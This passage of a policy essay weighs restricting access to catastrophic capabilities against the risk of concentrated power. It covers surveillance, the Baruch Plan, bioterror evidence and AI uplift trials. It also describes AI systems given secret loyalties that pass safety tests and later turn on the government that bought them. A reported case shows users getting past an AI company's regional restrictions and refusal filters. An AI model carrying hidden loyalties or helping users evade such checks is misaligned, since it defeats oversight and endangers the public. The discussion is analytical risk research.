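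In principle, defences seem able to raise the threshold for pandemics. Bringing the number of new infections per case below one would turn a potential global disaster into a local outbreak, and people could do this by combining several imperfect measures that don't require knowledge of the particular virus. But these measures would have to be in place before the first attack. Plans to build them protect nobody, so delaying the spread of the capability by a few years until they are ready could be very valuable. Defences against ordinary viruses might also fail to protect people from something like mirror life, so the threshold could rise for some biological capabilities but not others.

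Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a threshold that defence has hardly moved. Shelters and food stocks could save many lives after a nuclear war, but nobody has found a way to protect a city from a bomb that goes off inside it. Societies have not had to find one because few people can obtain the material for a bomb. If a cheap substitute for that material appeared, as in Bostrom's "easy nukes" story, no known defence would make wide access to it safe.

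## What restricting access risks, and how to weigh it

If no defence works, governments can still try to keep the capability from nearly everyone. This has been easier with nuclear weapons because the material they need is scarce. Restricting something that anyone could make from common ingredients would require far more power over people's lives, and whoever held that power might abuse it.

### Watching everyone

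Bostrom first considers milder measures a government could take, such as suppressing dangerous information, restricting materials and equipment, catching more attackers, or assessing risks more carefully before research begins. Each helps against some dangers, but none works in general, for much the same reasons as in his "easy nukes" story. Even a good risk assessment protects people only if someone acts on it. He concludes that general protection would require both policing that can stop almost any individual in time and global governance that can make every state cooperate.

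He illustrates the policing with an imagined "High-tech Panopticon", named after a prison design in which one guard could watch every inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive. If it detects something suspicious, an officer at a monitoring station looks at the pictures and can ask the wearer to explain, or send a drone or the police. He estimates that watching the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of global GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year. The savings from a reduction in ordinary crime might exceed that cost.

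Such a system would have to stop almost every attempt. Suppose that one person in a million cannot be deterred, the figure Bostrom finds plausible, and that each of these 8,000 people tries once to release something that could kill billions. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all, the police could miss no more than about one attempt in 76,000. They would also arrest many harmless people. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, which would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners if there were 8,000 plotters.

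Even if most countries policed well, a single state that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would endanger everyone else. Bostrom compares such a state, however well governed in other ways, to a failed state that shelters pirates. Someone would therefore need the power to overrule it. That could be a world government or, in theory, a dominant superpower.

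Bostrom also doubts that governments could wait until the danger was obvious. The system would take many years to build, but the time between a scientific publication and the first attack might be only days or hours. Governments could build the system early and leave it mostly unused, but a later government could then turn it against its own people, a risk he calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

Bostrom's paper is openly one-sided, and says little about the disadvantages of stronger surveillance and global governance because he thinks people already know them well. He does mention that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, it might never let anyone try an alternative. He doesn't judge whether the measures would be good overall. He claims only that the vulnerable world hypothesis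 is a reason in their favour, and that the reason is stronger the more likely the hypothesis is to be true. He adds that a careful system built in calm times could even reduce the risk of tyranny, if the alternative is a cruder one built in a panic.

Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, describes how surveillance that people need against rogue users of AI could spread to other purposes and become permanent. He rates the severity of lasting global totalitarianism as moderate to high but its plausibility as low, partly because totalitarian states are rare. He makes clear that these ratings are first impressions. The rarity of such states is also weaker evidence about a future in which governments have already set up such surveillance.

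### The plan to put the atomic bomb under one authority

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed global governance of this kind for a single technology. A committee chaired by Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, took advice from a panel that included Oppenheimer. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the committee and the panel recommended an international authority with a worldwide monopoly over most of the important parts of atomic energy.

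The authority was to own the facilities and materials needed for a bomb, and rely less on inspecting those owned by others. This makes violations easier to identify. An inspector at a national uranium plant has to work out what the owners intend to do with the uranium, but if no nation is allowed to run such a plant, its existence is already a violation.

Bernard Baruch, who led the American negotiators, presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He had added "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. Under the plan, the United States would eliminate its bombs once the authority could ensure that no other state was able to build one (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

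Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban nuclear weapons and only then discuss how to check that everyone was complying. He also refused to give up the veto.

Either order would have left one side exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to accept foreign control while the United States still had the bomb. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up the bomb before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. It was rapidly demobilising its army at the time and feared the Soviet troops in Europe. A transition that exposed neither side would have been hard to design, because a country can dismantle bombs much faster than an international body can take over a worldwide industry.

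On 31 December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council meant the vote had no practical effect.

A better offer might not have changed the outcome. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on documents from Stalin's files. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. His foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, publicly condemned the plan as a way to keep the American monopoly. After one of the Soviet delegation's scientific advisers warned that the country appeared to oppose inspection altogether, Molotov added inspection to the Soviet proposals with Stalin's approval. Adding it did not mean that either man wanted an agreement. Forty years later, Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would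 not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

The Americans were not very flexible either. According to the Department of Energy, officials disagreed about the veto but never considered concessions on the plan as a whole. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, found that the American government had lost whatever hope it had in international control by mid-1946. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They also found that radical schemes can win wide support when people fear for their survival, but that some of this support is cynical and fades quickly.

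One failure doesn't show that every such plan would fail, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn against drawing conclusions from the outcome alone. They also say AI would be harder to control because private companies develop it, businesses around the world already use it, and verifying what a rival is building is harder. On the other hand, the great powers of 1946 had incompatible economic systems and knew less about each other than today's great powers do.

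The plan's failure did not lead to general access. A much weaker body, the IAEA, began work in 1957, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), a blog post, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The nuclear record supports this, although the scarcity of bomb material is a large part of why so few states have the weapons. Relying on partial enforcement would be risky if one missed bomb could end civilisation.

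### How a few people could take power with AI

Under all these plans, someone still has capabilities that everyone else is forbidden to have. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that with advanced AI this could itself lead to catastrophe, because a small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy.

People who seize power have always needed helpers, and the helpers can refuse. Bostrom mentions that the plotters of the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. The briefcases did little to help them, and the coup collapsed within days, partly because soldiers would not attack the crowds around the Russian parliament.

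Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could remove this protection. First, a head of government or military commander could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him, so nobody would be left to refuse an illegal order. Second, the leaders of an AI company could build secret loyalties into their systems. Military robots with such loyalties might pass every safety test, enter service and later turn on the government that bought them. Third, a few officials or executives could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than people at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking, and could use it to gain power step by step until a coup was easy.

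The same paper proposes safeguards for each. AI companies should set rules about what their systems will help anyone do, and enforce them against their own executives. They should let auditors look for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several independent parties. Governments should set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading companies more closely, and buy AI for critical purposes from more than one supplier. If an army buys its robots from three companies, a disloyal executive at one of them controls only a third of the robots.

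This forecast concerns systems much more capable than those armies and ministries now use. Some of the safeguards are also more reliable than others. Buying from several suppliers is ordinary practice in many industries, but finding a deliberately hidden loyalty may be very difficult. A government planning a coup would also have little interest in enforcing its principles.

None of these safeguards requires public access to dangerous capabilities. Most would work by adding a few people who can see what the leaders are doing and stop them.

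### Whether a monopoly could be tolerable

*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues that a monopoly is necessary and "probably ok", even though it would put everyone else at the mercy of a few people. The post argues that neither deterrence nor defence is likely to contain cheap weapons, and predicts that the American and Chinese governments will control the most advanced AI and prevent everyone else from building it.

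The post's case for tolerating this is that AI might make the world so rich that a tiny share of its output could give everyone an extraordinarily good life. If the rulers controlled a thousand times today's output and gave away a thousandth of it, ordinary people would receive as much as the whole world now produces. Most people care about others at least a little, so a few generous rulers might be enough. Less generous rulers could not easily remove them, because the generous ones would also have devastating weapons and could threaten to retaliate. In the post's view, inequality isn't a problem in itself if the people at the bottom live comfortably.

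The commenter who wants ordinary people to be able to threaten their rulers replies that the urge to dominate is often stronger than altruism. Rulers could feed everyone with a tiny share of their resources, but they could also spend that share on humiliating and controlling people. The commenter adds that the rich turn money into political power, for instance by lobbying and buying newspapers, so people who are comfortable but powerless will not stay comfortable for long.

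Generous rulers would also offer less protection than the post suggests. Its model is North Korea, whose nuclear weapons deter a much stronger country from attacking. A dictator's threat to retaliate to save himself is easy to believe. An altruist's threat is harder to believe, because the catastrophe he threatened would kill many of the people he meant to protect. The post suggests that advanced AI could make such threats binding, but nobody knows whether this would work.

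The risk of permanent tyranny also grows with each new ruler. Suppose each one has a 90 per cent chance of being decent, and a single bad one can make tyranny permanent. The chance that ten rulers in a row are decent is only about 35 per cent. The post favours locking in rights and welfare from the start, which would avoid this problem if someone could achieve it.

The post is most persuasive about the worst weapons. A comfortable life under unaccountable rulers is better than extinction, and even a harsh tyranny might be, since the survivors could one day overthrow it. But the argument depends on wider access being likely to cause extinction. Accepting permanent rule by a few people would be a very large sacrifice to restrict access to a weapon that could destroy one city.

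### A simple model of the trade-off

Both dangers can go into one formula. The following is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate of any real risk.

Let N be the number of holders and p the chance that any one of them misuses the capability in a given year. Let s be the severity of one misuse compared with an entrenched tyranny, so that s = 1 means equally bad. Let c be the yearly chance that a single holder would establish such a tyranny. Suppose also that this chance falls in proportion as holders are added, because each makes it harder for another to dominate. Then:

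yearly risk = N × p × s + c ÷ N

The first part is the danger from misuse, which grows with every holder. The second is the danger from concentration, which shrinks. Adding a holder increases the first by p × s and reduces the second by about c ÷ N². The total is lowest where these are equal:

N = √(c ÷ (p × s))

Suppose c is 0.02, a 2 per cent chance of tyranny each year under one holder, and p is one in a million. The best number of holders is about 141 if misuse is as bad as tyranny, and about 141,000 if misuse is only a millionth as bad.

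| Number of holders | Yearly risk if s = 1 | Yearly risk if s = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 141 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.000002 |
| 141,000 | 0.14 | 0.0000003 |
| 1 million | 1 | 0.000001 |

A yearly risk of 1 means an average of one loss as bad as tyranny every year. With s = 1, a single holder is about 70 times as dangerous as 141 holders, and a million holders are more than 3,000 times as dangerous as 141. Going from one holder to ten removes 90 per cent of the danger of tyranny, which fits the coup paper's advice to share systems with several parties.

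As misuse becomes more severe, the best number of holders falls smoothly, shrinking tenfold for each hundredfold increase in severity. A legislature could set a threshold at any point, but it could not derive that point from the formula.

A sharp threshold would need a jump in s, such as the one that occurs when an attack becomes too destructive for civilisation to recover. If a slightly more destructive version of a weapon raised s from 0.001 to 1, the best number of holders would fall from about 4,500 to 141. For a weapon that could kill everyone, someone who thinks extinction is a hundred times worse than tyranny would use s = 100, and the best number of holders would be 14.

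Nobody knows p or c to within a factor of ten, and probably not to within a hundred. Because the best number of holders depends on the square root of p, a hundredfold error in p changes it only tenfold. Small errors in the number of holders also add little risk, since having twice as many as ideal raises the total risk by only a quarter. But the form of the second part is a guess too. If the danger of tyranny fell with the square root of N instead of with N itself, the best number for s = 1 would be about 460.

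### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that all holders are equally trustworthy, and this assumption greatly affects the result. Suppose 100 well-run institutions each have a one in 100 million chance of misusing the capability in a year, while everyone else has a one in 100,000 chance. With c still at 0.02, the best number of holders is exactly 100 for any severity s between 0.2 and 200. A clear cutoff for access can therefore come from differences in trustworthiness between holders, even if danger rises smoothly with destructive power.

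If only trustworthy institutions are given access, someone has to decide which ones qualify, and can use that power to reward friends and exclude rivals. The chosen institutions may also change as new people take charge.

Holders may also deter one another from attacking, as Waltz argued for nuclear states, in which case p falls as N grows. But they could also collude, and ten companies acting together are no safer than one. Bostrom suggests building mutual checks into a surveillance system, so that it works only when several independent parties all give permission and shows each official only what he or she needs to know.

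Suppose five parties must all agree before the system can be used, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupt. If they are independent, the chance that all five are corrupt is one in 10 billion. But any one of them can also block the system. If each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing or being unavailable in an emergency, the system will fail about 23 per cent of the time. A design that protects well against tyranny may therefore be too slow to stop an attack.

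Theft can give the capability to people nobody chose to hold it. If each of 141 holders had a 1 per cent chance of having the capability stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 76 per cent. A single holder is easier to guard, though not perfectly safe. Spies in the Manhattan Project helped the Soviet Union build its bomb, but Bostrom writes that the Soviet effort would have succeeded within another year or two without them. The model also leaves out accidents, including those inside AI companies, which can happen without anyone intending misuse or tyranny.

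The largest omission may be the capability's benefits. A formula that includes only dangers can give 141 as the right number of holders for something millions of people need.

### Using a capability without holding it

People can often benefit from a capability without controlling it. A patient gets an X-ray without owning the machine. Bostrom proposes something similar for DNA synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order. A few closely monitored companies would make DNA for customers, instead of anybody being able to buy a synthesis machine. A biologist could still order what she needed, but the company could refuse a dangerous request. In the model's terms, thousands of laboratories would benefit while N stayed small.

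The post on offence-dominant weapons describes how the same arrangement could work for AI. Anyone could use a superhuman AI medical researcher to look for new drugs, but it would not help them develop a biological weapon.

This does much less to reduce the danger of concentration, because a provider that can refuse dangerous requests can also refuse harmless ones. A company could cut off a competitor, or a government its critics. Access protects people from the provider only if someone else also has a say in who gets it.

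In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, Asawa and Gonzalez wrote in June 2026 that people were wrongly presenting the choice as one between a few powerful companies and unrestricted release. AI companies may be right about the dangers, but they also profit from rules that keep competitors out. Outside researchers already test some models, but the companies decide which researchers get access, what they may examine and when their access ends.

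They want governments, industry and philanthropists to fund new institutions that would do their own advanced research and advise policymakers. Trusted researchers could examine a model's inner workings under secure conditions, without the company having to publish the model. They compare this with medicine, where companies develop drugs but don't make the final decision on whether they are safe. They also point out that even when governments kept weapons designs secret, enough independent scientists understood nuclear physics to warn the public and challenge official policy.

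Asawa and Gonzalez offer only a sketch. A body that depends on AI companies for money and computing power may not stay independent of them, and secure access for researchers doesn't help an ordinary customer whose account a company has closed. Competition between providers would help such customers, since a person refused by one could try another. But someone with a dangerous request could do the same, so the providers would need a common list of what to refuse, and preferably an outside body to hear appeals.

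Monitored access works only while the capability is hard to reproduce. Screening by a DNA company prevents misuse only if customers can't easily make the DNA themselves, and a refusal by an AI company does so only if they can't run an equally capable model on their own computers. As the equipment gets cheaper, monitored access protects people for a while and gives them time to build defences. Once anyone can reproduce the capability, a government that still wants to prevent every misuse has to go back to watching people.

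## How many would try, and how many could succeed

How closely a government would have to watch people depends on how many would use a catastrophic capability if they had it. Sotos's formula accounts for this with P, the chance that any one holder triggers the catastrophe in a given year. P is the chance that a holder tries multiplied by the chance that the attempt works. If one holder in a million tries each year and one attempt in a hundred succeeds, P is one in 100 million.

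Nobody has measured the chance that someone would attempt an attack with a weapon that could kill millions, or the chance that the attempt would succeed. The evidence comes instead from groups that wanted such weapons, from smaller attacks, and from experiments on how far beginners get in a laboratory.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo is the clearest example of a group that wanted a global catastrophe and had the money to pursue one. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) describes how its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that Aum had to bring about the apocalypse, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. After failing to win seats in parliament, the group turned to violence. It sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a device to cause earthquakes.

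Few violent groups have had resources comparable to those of Aum Shinrikyo, which had thousands of members, some of them trained scientists, and assets commonly estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars. In the early 1990s it repeatedly tried to attack people with botulinum toxin and anthrax, but there is no evidence that either killed anyone. Its attacks with the nerve agent sarin killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and thirteen on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. The subway attack also injured thousands.

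Aum had money, scientists, several years and no moral restraint, yet its most advanced weapons killed about twenty people. Many terrorists have killed more with a single bomb. This is good evidence that biological weapons were hard to make in the 1990s, but much weaker evidence about the future, because Aum was motivated but lacked skill. The police also failed to stop the group before the subway attack, although it had been making and testing weapons for years.

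### Who might want to end humanity

Kallenborn and Ackerman identify three beliefs that could lead a group to want the end of humanity, or at least of civilisation. They say the philosopher Émile Torres, who has written about people with such motives, drew their attention to the third.

| Belief | Reasoning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cathartic utopianism | The corrupt world must end so that a better one can replace it | Aum Shinrikyo; the Covenant, the Sword and the Arm of the Lord, an American far-right group; Heaven's Gate, an American UFO cult |
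| Extreme environmentalism | Other species can flourish only without humans, or without industrial civilisation | The Gaia Liberation Front, whose manifesto calls humankind a virus; Kaczynski, who wanted to destroy civilisation but not the species |
| Strong negative utilitarianism | Reducing suffering matters most, so ending all human life would be a kindness | No violent group so far, although the philosopher R. N. Smart described a "benevolent world-exploder" in 1958 |

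The number of people who hold omnicidal beliefs is a poor guide to how many would act on them, since most of these examples did not involve an attempt to end the world. The members of Heaven's Gate killed themselves, not other people. The Gaia Liberation Front is known for its writings. The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola said he would give his own life to press a button that killed millions, but he never sought the means to do so.

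A group's beliefs also limit which weapons it would want. The American group RISE planned to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries, so it needed a weapon that its members could survive and that left the planet habitable.

Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that, among 8 billion people, at least a handful would decide to exterminate humanity, but they find some comfort in how hard it would be for one person to do this alone. Members of a group usually need to share a motive, and few ideologies could unite several people around killing everyone. Individuals may have stranger motives than any ideology provides, such as delusions or a wish to take everyone else with them when they die.

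Recruiting people is also risky. RISE collapsed in 1972 after two of its recruits went to the authorities. If each person a plotter approaches has a one-in-five chance of informing the police, a plot that needs ten recruits has only about an 11 per cent chance of staying secret. This protection disappears once one person can do the work alone. A technology that reduces the necessary team from five people to one may therefore increase the danger much more than fivefold.

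### Three routes to catastrophe

The most obvious way for such people to succeed is an *existential attack*, which aims to end humanity or civilisation within a fairly short time. Kallenborn and Ackerman think engineered microbes are the only existing weapon that could plausibly let terrorists do this, because microbes can multiply and spread by themselves. Terrorists could not plausibly get enough nuclear bombs to do the same. They might try to trick nuclear states into fighting each other, but that would work only if political and military leaders reacted exactly as the terrorists hoped.

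A terrorist could also sabotage a defence against some other catastrophe, which Kallenborn and Ackerman call an *existential spoiler*. If a huge asteroid were heading for Earth, an insider who ruined the mission to deflect it could help to kill everyone without directly harming anybody. This might take no more skill than many terrorist groups already have, but the opportunity would arise only if such an asteroid were approaching. At most other times, sabotage would achieve little. For example, if terrorists disrupted a climate summit, governments could hold another a few weeks later.

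The last route, *systemic harm*, doesn't require anyone to want a catastrophe. Suppose terrorists kill several thousand people with a pathogen, and frightened governments ban much of the research that uses similar techniques. Scientists might then lack the tools to fight a much worse natural pandemic. A large attack could also distract governments from other dangers, or lead them to remove the safeguards from a powerful AI system so they can use it to hunt the attackers.

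Only the existential attack fits a threshold of destructive power well. The harm from a small bomb that goes off at the worst possible moment depends little on the bomb's power. Restricting the most destructive capabilities would leave some of this danger in place. But sabotage and systemic harm both depend on bad luck or other people's bad decisions, so they probably add little to the risk in most years.

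Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the likelihood of terrorists causing existential harm is "extremely low, at least in the near to medium term". Such an attack would need expertise and resources far beyond those of a typical terrorist group, or even one with a state sponsor. They don't rule it out because the level of skill required keeps falling. Student teams in an annual biology competition now present projects that only experienced staff in advanced laboratories could have done several years earlier. Experts disagree about how far this trend will go. Some think the danger is overblown because so much about genetics remains unknown, while others think serious threats are close to certain.

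Kallenborn and Ackerman's assessment is careful, but they call it preliminary and give no number, so it cannot establish where a threshold lies. "Extremely low" could mean one in ten thousand a year or one in a billion, and wide access might be disastrous at the first figure but tolerable at the second. They also warn that past failures may be a biased guide, because a successful attempt might look quite different from the failed ones.

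### What the casualty records can show

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* concludes that most bioterrorists are very bad at carrying out attacks. It observes that the median number of deaths in the non-state incidents on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist events is zero. The list also leaves out would-be attackers whom the police caught before they released anything.

The claim fits the best-known cases. In 1984, followers of the guru Rajneesh made 751 people in Oregon ill with salmonella but killed nobody. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people.

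The danger, however, comes from the deadliest attacks, and a median doesn't reflect how many people they kill. If ten attacks kill nobody and an eleventh kills a million people, the median is zero, but the average is about 91,000 deaths per attack.

Very deadly attacks can account for much of the expected death toll even when nobody has seen one. Suppose, for illustration, that slightly more than half of all attacks kill nobody, and that among the rest the chance of killing at least x people is 1 ÷ x, up to the whole population of 8 billion. Only about one attack in two million would then kill a million people or more. A list of 100 attacks would almost certainly include none that large, yet attacks of that size would account for about 42 per cent of all expected deaths. Real attacks may well follow a much safer pattern, but a short list of small attacks can't show which pattern is correct.

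The records also reflect the tools that people had at the time. Aum's members could not ask an AI model why an experiment had failed. None of the attackers on the list had a pathogen known to be capable of killing a large part of humanity, so their death tolls are weak evidence of what would happen if someone did. The list supports only the more modest claim that people rarely attempt biological attacks, and that those who have tried so far have usually lacked the ability to do much harm.

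### Whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory

If a lack of skill has been the main protection, it matters how much AI can make up for that lack. Researchers call this *uplift*, meaning how much better a person does at a harmful task with a tool than without it.

AI models already do extremely well on written biology tests. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI, a researcher who had helped test uplift in a laboratory recalled that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. AI also helps novices with computer-based tasks. In one study, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

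*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial so far of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. Researchers randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a well-stocked laboratory on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus, though the virus used was harmless.

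Three of the tasks formed the core of the process. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 per cent) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, but with so few successes the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

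The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming that about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group would succeed. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Their other results lean slightly towards uplift. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks, and for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step. When Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Participants in both groups rated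 YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Five beginners in the internet group completed the core tasks without AI, so that group's result is only partly reassuring. Completing these tasks is still far from making a weapon, because the researchers supplied the materials and divided the process into separate and sometimes simplified tasks. But a real attacker could spend more than eight weeks on the work or start with some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete beginners do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

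### Why the help failed, and whether newer models would do better

One explanation for the result is *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot easily get from a text. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, says that producing a deadly agent takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. A scientist also has to work out why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix it.

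If this were the whole explanation, better models might make little difference. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) identifies another cause, based on the participants' conversations and notebooks. One task began with a planning step on the computer, where a model should have been most useful. The original records suggested that 56 people in the AI group had got this step right but only 12 of them finished the task, which made the physical work look like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 people had used a plan that could have worked. The success rate in the physical part might therefore have been as high as 12 in 29 (41 per cent), instead of 12 in 56 (21 per cent).

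Many of the failures therefore began with bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that the simplest forms of biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills. Both articles come from SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent biological attacks. They give good reasons to expect more uplift from newer models, but only another trial could measure it.

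No such trial seems to have reported results yet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear uplift, lists two earlier laboratory trials, but they had only eight and ten participants. In a newer test, described in the AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), beginners had five hours to write a plan with the help of one of two AI models, and never entered a laboratory. The company acknowledges that the result was not statistically significant, and says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. The best evidence so far about physical work is for models more than a year old.

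### What one AI company found among its users

A trial can show people's abilities but not what they choose to do with them. Companies that run AI models on their own servers can see some of those choices. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which people had used the company's Claude models for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic believed that no private company had published such evidence before.

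In one case, a platform that served dozens of life scientists hid their location to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions. One user asked for help with a grant application for research at a military research institute. The research would make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's filter blocked the request. The platform's developer then sent prompts to other companies' more permissive models when Claude would refuse them.

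Another researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters kept this work off its better models, and the company judged that its weaker ones provided mainly clerical help. In a third case, the model Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a whole grant application for research on relatives of the smallpox virus. The other two cases involved toxins and venoms that could lead to new medicines or poisons. One of those researchers asked Claude to describe the substances vaguely in progress reports.

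Anthropic does not claim that any of these people intended harm. They were working scientists, and all five projects could have had legitimate purposes. The company reviewed 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It says the cases are not evidence that an attack with Claude's help is imminent.

The disclosure cannot be used to estimate P. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so they do not show how common such use is, and it did not identify anyone as a would-be attacker. Anthropic also sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that companies should offer advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users.

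The cases complicate Amodei's picture of a disturbed loner who gains a specialist's skill, because the people in them already had skills and some had state funding. Their own motives may not be the ones that matter. Thousands of scientists worked for Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, and most of them believed their research was basic or defensive, so asking each of them about their intentions would have identified very few dangerous people.

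### How wide the range is

The best available estimates of the overall risk come from *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, in which Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and experts. They asked for the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3 per cent. A quarter of respondents said 0.005 per cent or less, and a quarter said 1 per cent or more.

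Most respondents had expected AI to help the novices in Hong's trial much more than it did. After they learned the results, their median forecast for the outbreak fell only slightly, to 0.2 per cent. When they considered an imaginary trial in which AI raised the success rate from 5 to 25 per cent, their median forecast rose to 0.7 per cent, so they thought a fivefold increase in novices' success rate would roughly double the risk.

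Dividing these forecasts by the number of holders gives a rough estimate of P. Nobody knows that number either, so the table uses 1,000 as a low guess and Sotos's 180,000 as a high one.

| Yearly chance of a large outbreak | Chance per holder if there are 1,000 | Chance per holder if there are 180,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 per cent | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 3.6 billion |
| 0.3 per cent | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 60 million |
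| 1 per cent | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 18 million |

The highest figure is 36,000 times the lowest. Disagreement between the forecasters accounts for a factor of 200 in this difference, and uncertainty about the number of holders accounts for the remaining factor of 180. Even this range is too narrow, because half of the respondents gave answers at or beyond its ends.

The chance per holder of a deliberate attack that ended civilisation should be lower than these figures, perhaps much lower, because the forecasts include laboratory accidents and an outbreak that kills 100,000 people is far from the end of civilisation. But the figures describe people who have the skills now. The average chance per holder could rise if AI or cheaper equipment gave the same ability to people with less to lose.

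For civilisation to have a median survival time of 1,000 years with 180,000 holders, Sotos's formula requires each holder's yearly chance of using the weapon to be no more than one in 260 million. The last column of the table has figures above and below that limit, so the evidence can't settle whether 180,000 holders would be too many. If everyone alive were a holder, no record of good behaviour could show that people met the formula's limit. Even if all of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived had each held such a weapon for 70 years and never used it, the record would be too short by a factor of five.

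## Setting the line by the size and frequency of harm

If nobody can say how likely each holder is to cause a catastrophe, a government can first decide how often it would tolerate a disaster of a given size, and then ask which capabilities would cause such disasters more often than that. Regulators of hazardous industries have worked this way for decades.

### Frequency–number curves

Safety engineers describe the danger from a chemical plant with a *frequency–number curve*. For each number of deaths N, the curve gives F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. The regulator draws a limit on the same graph. The limit slopes downwards, because an accident that kills more people must be rarer to be tolerable.

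Regulators need this graph because a limit on each person's risk does not limit how many people could die together. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regards a yearly risk of death of one in a million as very low for any one person. Each person would face that risk from a technology that had a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everyone on Earth, and also from one that killed 8,000 people a year in separate accidents.

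The British limit for large accidents is a single point on the graph. According to HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds one in 5,000 a year. The figure came from a political decision about the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Investigators had estimated the danger to people living nearby, Parliament discussed their reports, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

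The Dutch figures are in the *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (Staatsblad, 2004), an official decree on establishments that handle dangerous substances. They are 10⁻⁵ a year for accidents that kill 10 or more people, 10⁻⁷ for 100 or more and 10⁻⁹ for 1,000 or more. All three fit the formula F = 10⁻³ ÷ N², so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer.

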